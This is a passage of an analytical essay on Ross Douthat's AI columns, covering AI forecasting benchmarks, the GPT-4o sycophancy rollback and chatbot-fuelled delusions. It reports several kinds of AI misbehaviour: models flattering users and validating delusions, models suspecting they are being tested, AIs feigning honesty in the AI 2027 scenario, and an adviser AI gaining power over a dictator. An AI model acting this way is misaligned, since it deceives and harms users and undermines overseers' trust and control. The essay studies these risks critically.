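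Livingston's long quotation from the sociologist Philip Slater is more useful. In *The Pursuit of Loneliness* (1970), Slater described technology as a servant that had come to dominate the household, "too powerful to fire". He wrote that people wonder what an invention will do to their lives but never ask whether they want it. Aaronson did ask that about GPT, and his answer was a reasonable reply to Slater, because rejecting a technology can also be ruinous. He noted that the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s had felt sure they were saving the world, and he blamed them for forcing a greater reliance on fossil fuels.

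*Demons and ChatGPT*, a June 2025 essay in First Things, seems to raise a more basic objection. It describes the chatbot as a "statistical pattern-completion engine" with no mind, soul or intention. If so, nobody has summoned anything, and users who sense a spirit are seeing their own appetites reflected. That reflection resembles the mirror in Douthat's February column.

But the essay also offers a reply, drawn from Augustine's account of diviners who read animal entrails or the flight of birds. In his account, the signs meant nothing, but the observer's hidden vices led him to mistake a coincidence for a revelation, and demons encouraged the mistake. Entrails have no mind either, so an AI's lack of one can't settle whether a spirit is using it. The essay concedes that this is "impossible to say" in any given case, and nobody could test such a claim. Its advice is to treat AI as a tool with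 no inherent claim on our attention or trust, which an atheist could also accept because it doesn't depend on whether spirits are involved.

### Apparent obedience

Douthat's phrase can describe a servant that obeys while hiding its own aims, or one that follows orders faithfully and ruins its master by doing so. The first possibility worries AI researchers because some recent models show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

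Faust fits the second meaning better. In Marlowe's play, Mephistophilis openly tells Faustus that he must give up his soul, and Faustus signs the contract in blood and receives twenty-four years of service. The bargain ruins him without any hidden plan, because he gets what he asked for on terms he has read.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

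The cause lay in the stage of training that rewards a model for good replies. OpenAI's score for a reply combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In simplified form the total is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k,$$

where each $r$ is one signal and each $w$ its weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. People sometimes prefer to be agreed with, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the fault down to too much attention to short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

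Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked mostly good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on the 28th. This is apparent obedience in Douthat's sense, but it required no hidden aim, because the model was doing what its training had rewarded. Users enjoyed the result, and OpenAI counted their approval as a reason to release it. OpenAI has since promised to let problems of personality and honesty block a launch even when the metrics look good.

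Some users had much worse experiences. On 13 June 2025 The New York Times (2025) published a report by Kashmir Hill on people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used it for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he began discussing the theory that we live in a computer simulation, according to The Star's reprint of the report's opening, *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). In an excerpt at Longreads (2025), the chatbot tells him that the world was built to contain him but failed, and that he is "waking up". Torres, who had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, said that the chatbot almost killed him.

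Another user, Allyson, was a 29-year-old mother of two small children who felt lonely in her marriage. According to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*, she began using ChatGPT in March to reach her subconscious or a higher plane, as one might use a Ouija board. She came to believe that she was talking to nonphysical entities, and that one of them, Kael, was her true partner instead of her husband. An excerpt at Information for Practice adds that she had a degree in psychology and a master's in social work, and told Hill that she knew what mental illness looks like. Douthat's comparison fits her case closely, because she wanted contact with a nonhuman mind and the program gave her what seemed to be one.

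Torres's case also shows how easily a person could confuse the two kinds of apparent obedience. When he told the chatbot to stop flattering him and tell the truth, it replied, "You were supposed to break." It claimed to have broken twelve other people and said that he was the first to survive and demand reform. This reads like a demon's confession, but Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, explained it more simply as the chatbot "still being sycophantic". Torres had demanded a dark truth, and the chatbot gave him one in which he was the hero. His story seems to meet Aaronson's condition for a dangerous failure, since an actual person came to harm.

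The withdrawn update can't explain either case by itself. Allyson started more than a month before it, and Torres's conversations about the simulation came after OpenAI had removed it, so the tendency to please existed before the update and continued after the rollback. A newspaper report also can't show how common such experiences are, or what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. Abdullahi's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reproduces OpenAI's reply to the Times, in which the company said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce "existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" places part of the cause in the user, which is hard to reconcile with what Hill reported about Torres.

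Yudkowsky told Hill that, to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". He was describing a third party missing from Faust's bargain, a company that may profit while the servant pleases its master. The incentive is real, but within days OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked.

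## "Fear of an A.I. Pundit": prediction, advice and power

Douthat wrote his third column, *Fear of an A.I. Pundit*, just after Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley figures signed the open letter asking for a pause in AI experiments. The column begins with a fable from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Some sparrows decide that life would be easier with an owl to build nests and watch for predators, so they set off to find an egg or a chick to raise. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow, thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that getting one will be hard enough. Scronkfinkle stays behind with a few friends to work out how to tame one, though they have no owl to practise on and the search party could return with one at any moment.

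Douthat thought the fable captured how people alarmed by AI see it, but that their job is harder than Scronkfinkle's because sparrows know what an owl is and what it could do to them. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, so nobody can give "a clear description of the claws and beak". He argued that people usually restrain a technology once they know what they are afraid of. The nuclear test bans came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The campaign to limit children's use of social media is strong because families have lived with it for years, whereas it would have been hard to persuade anyone to regulate TikTok in 1993.

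He granted that none of this makes the alarm wrong, and that the uncertainty might even justify more fear. His argument is about politics, and on that subject it seems mostly right. One exception came in 1974, when leading biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments before anyone had been harmed. But they could name the danger they feared, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. People worried about superintelligence had described no danger that specific.

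### Assad's odds

Douthat admitted that he struggled to picture specific doom scenarios, or even to know what people meant by "superintelligence". He therefore asked whether a much greater intelligence would find it significantly easier to predict the future, a narrower question that doesn't require a theory of consciousness. The question suited a columnist, since people at dinner parties kept asking him who would win the next primary. He considered himself decent at predicting large trends but no better than anyone else at predicting particular events. He understood the forces behind Donald Trump, for example, but kept predicting that Trump would not be the Republican nominee in 2016.

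The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls people "superforecasters" if they consistently estimate the probability of world events more accurately than average. Douthat took an example from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner. Early in the Syrian civil war, an average pundit might have put the chance of Bashar al-Assad losing power within six months at about 40%. The superforecasters put it below 25%, and Assad stayed in power.

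The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Taking the superforecasters' figure as exactly 25%, the Assad question works out like this:

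| Forecast that Assad falls | Score if he stays | Score if he falls |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

The superforecasters' score was less than half the pundits'. But one event is weak evidence of who forecasts better, as Douthat acknowledged, because the dictator may have beaten the odds. If the true chance of his fall was 40%, he would still have survived six times out of ten, and each time the pundits would have scored worse despite giving the correct probability. Even if the true chance was 25%, the superforecasters' score would be better by only 0.0225 per question on average, and the gap on any one question varies by much more than that through chance. It would take roughly 130 independent questions like this one to distinguish the difference clearly from luck.

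### Diminishing returns

AI already recognises patterns that people can't. Douthat's example is a system that can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina at above-average rates, for reasons that remain unclear. He imagined a machine applying the same ability to world politics and foreseeing a particular plot, including the month and the conspirators' names. This would resemble "psychohistory", the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that lets its inventor guide people through the fall of a galactic empire. Douthat didn't expect this to happen, because he assumed that intelligence brings "diminishing returns" in forecasting and that even endless simulations would yield probabilities not much more accurate than human ones.

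The Brier score gives this view a precise form. If an event has a true chance $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true chance of 25%, the first term is 0.1875, and the pundits' 40% forecast adds 0.0225. A perfect forecaster would score only about 11% better than they did. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the first term "irreducible error" and think trained humans are already close to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

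However, the "true chance" in the formula depends on what the forecaster knows. A coup next March might have a 5% chance for an analyst who reads the newspapers and a 90% chance for someone who has read the plotters' messages. An AI with access to those messages could name the conspirators without being any wiser than the analyst. Douthat's argument is about intelligence, and it may well be right, but a system that reads everything a government intercepts would also have far more information.

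*Superintelligence 8* quotes a broader objection of this kind that the computer scientist Ernest Davis made to Bostrom. Bostrom attributes humanity's enormous gain in physical power to a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis replied that Bostrom ignores a much larger earlier increase in brain size, so a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power.

### AI systems against superforecasters

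In 2023 Douthat could only guess about machine forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, now tests it on events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI explains, a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. A program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

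By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI as the best machine forecaster. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for and filters recent information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. A test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning a gap this large would be quite common if they were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

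The human forecasts in this comparison are old, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though teams do better than individuals. The firm also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

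The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but the suspicion about copying is reasonable. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they received with their questions. None reliably beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close, so the humans had no clear edge over the market either. This fits Douthat's view that there isn't much left to predict once many people have pooled what they know.

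Good Judgment offers a counterexample from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but the extra confidence improved their Brier score by less than 0.01. If the Fed had not cut rates, they would have received the maximum penalty of 1.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses current human forecasts, which avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals won by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer season, whose results came out on 1 December. The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from luck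 (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On 20 August a bot was leading Metaculus's summer cup, and bots held five of the top ten places.

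AI systems have caught up very quickly but have not clearly passed the best human forecasters, so Douthat's assumption has held so far. The next year or two should be a much harder test. If the systems keep improving at their recent rate, they will soon be well ahead. If they level off near the human experts, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right. Neither result would tell us much about whether AI could name conspirators, because entrants in these contests give probabilities on questions people have already thought to pose.

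An AI forecaster that is no more accurate than a human expert can still be valuable if it is fast and cheap. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked one for the chance that a project to prevent respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. It estimated 7%, using five minutes and $8 of computing credit. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander also met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, mainly by betting on more markets than a person could research. The founder didn't think he could do it again, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits.

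### An adviser who is always right, or only convincing

Douthat connected prediction to power through Alexander's story about a malevolent AI that attaches itself to the North Korean dictator Kim Jong-un and gradually takes over his country by giving excellent advice. Its political stratagems work, its military plans are faultless, and its product ideas make North Korea rich. The AI's behavior resembles the "apparent obedience" in Douthat's previous column, because it serves Kim well until he depends on it.

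Douthat treats the story as a case of "superforecasting prowess", so it becomes less plausible if detailed prediction is impossible. But only part of the adviser's success depends on prediction. Good product ideas require invention. A military planner needs to be better than the enemy's planners, which is easier than foreseeing the course of the war. A strong chess player can win without knowing the opponent's next move, by having a better answer to most of the possible moves. If better prediction has diminishing returns, Kim's adviser would be less impressive, but it could still do harm.

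An adviser could also gain influence by being persuasive, even if its advice was bad. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) treats persuasion as a skill like any other, in which an AI might match or exceed the most charming human manipulators. In the version of his column syndicated by Asharq Al-Awsat, Douthat worries about an adviser whose advice works and doesn't discuss persuasion. Fears that an AI might flatter a ruler into bad decisions or sway millions of voters are inferences from his theme. The Asharq Al-Awsat copy seems to break off before the column's end, just after the sentence on diminishing returns, and no fuller copy appears to be freely available, so he may have discussed persuasion in the missing part.

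In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, no AI will talk a dictator into handing over his country unless a gifted human adviser could have done it too. AI persuasion could still do a lot of harm, since human advisers have talked rulers into ruinous decisions, and a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once.

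A chatbot can also persuade people without unusual foresight, so Douthat's doubts about its ability to predict the future give little reassurance about its influence. Eugene Torres, the accountant whom ChatGPT drew into delusions, seems to have been won over by flattery and a story in which he was the hero, not by accurate forecasts. A user who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot might be even easier to sway.

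### A scenario with claws

In May 2025, Douthat interviewed the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote a forecast called "AI 2027", and heard the sort of concrete story he had said in 2023 was missing. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo describes companies automating programming in early 2027 and then AI research itself. In his scenario, progress speeds up because the AIs are now designing their successors, and within about a year AI systems are better than the best humans at everything. The United States and China each fear that the other will use such systems to gain a decisive military lead, so neither wants to slow down.

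In the scenario, the AIs have learned to appear honest, because training rewards them for seeming to follow the rules and nobody can check their real aims. Kokotajlo stressed that it was one scenario among many and said his own guess had already moved to 2028.

His story also has an adviser. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose superintelligences offer "wonderful forecasts with amazing research and data backing them up". They tell him they could transform the economy in one year if he removes the regulations, or in ten if he doesn't. China may be hearing the same advice. The president only has to think that his rival might take the offer, even if he doubts that the machines can see the future in detail. This makes the story a more convincing route to power than Kim's infallible counsellor.

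Douthat's doubts had also changed. He told Kokotajlo that he was most sceptical of the timeline, not necessarily of the outcome. Douthat, who had written about zoning, pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect design for a robot plumber would still need land, supply chains and people's permission. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the process to be much faster, because governments would create special zones without red tape.

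Douthat's newsletter the next day, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously. First, aggressive predictions about AI had recently been more accurate than cautious ones. Second, even slower progress could bring milder versions of the same troubles, with people feeling obsolete and some system causing a disaster. Third, many of the people running the industry believed in such futures, which matters whether or not they are right. He added that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska. The second reason best answers his 2023 complaint, because it doesn't require anyone to know what a superintelligence would be like. His *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* likewise starts from harms people can already see, such as students who struggle to read anything longer than a paragraph on a phone.

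By early 2026, Douthat was instead comparing himself, in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (Douthat, 2026), to a European around 1500 who has to learn about the Americas from explorers with every incentive to exaggerate. Some witnesses tell him that AI is like the internet, which he compares to finding a few profitable islands. Others expect a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which he compares to finding whole continents. A third group expects the end of the human era, and he likens them to Ponce de León looking for the Fountain of Youth.

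The middle view turned out to be right about the Americas, but Douthat didn't claim it must be right about AI. He said he couldn't tell readers what decisions to make, only that they should pay more attention. In 2023 he had argued that people rarely act on a danger before they have felt it, which helps explain why he now thought they needed urging.

In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, the writer Freddie deBoer attacked this column under its other headline, "Pay More Attention to AI". He found the request absurd because the media had talked about little else for three years. As evidence, Douthat had cited Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents debated consciousness and invented religions. DeBoer replied that the agents were only prompting each other. He quoted Sam Kriss, who thought the posts were what you would expect from a language model told to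 write as a language model on a forum for language models. DeBoer has the stronger argument about Moltbook, because the posts are easy to explain as role-play, for the same reasons as Sydney's replies, and they reveal little about how powerful AI will become.

DeBoer's main argument is weaker. He says nobody has to write essays explaining that indoor plumbing matters, so the importance of a technology that really transformed life would be obvious. He wanted to hear only about what AI was doing now. But this test works only once a technology has matured. A reader replied that the car's importance wasn't evident in 1880 and took decades to become so, and Douthat had already written that the meaning of Columbus's discovery took decades or even centuries to become clear. DeBoer also suspected that Douthat, who has written a fantasy novel, was longing for a more magical world. Even if he was right,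 that has no bearing on whether the explorers' reports are accurate. Some of the proof deBoer asked for arrived within months. In August, de Neufville explained that he had changed his mind about machine forecasters partly because language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics.
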